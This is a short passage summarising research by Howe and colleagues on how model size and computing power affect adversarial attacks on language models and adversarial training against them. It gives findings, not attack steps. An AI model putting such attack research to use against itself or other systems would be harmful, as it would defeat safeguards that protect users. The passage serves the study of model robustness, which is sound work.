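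Size does seem to help when developers train for robustness. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, although the training took more computing power overall. Attackers' success rate also rose smoothly with the computing power they used. In all the models tested, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did through adversarial training. The trends suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage as models grow.
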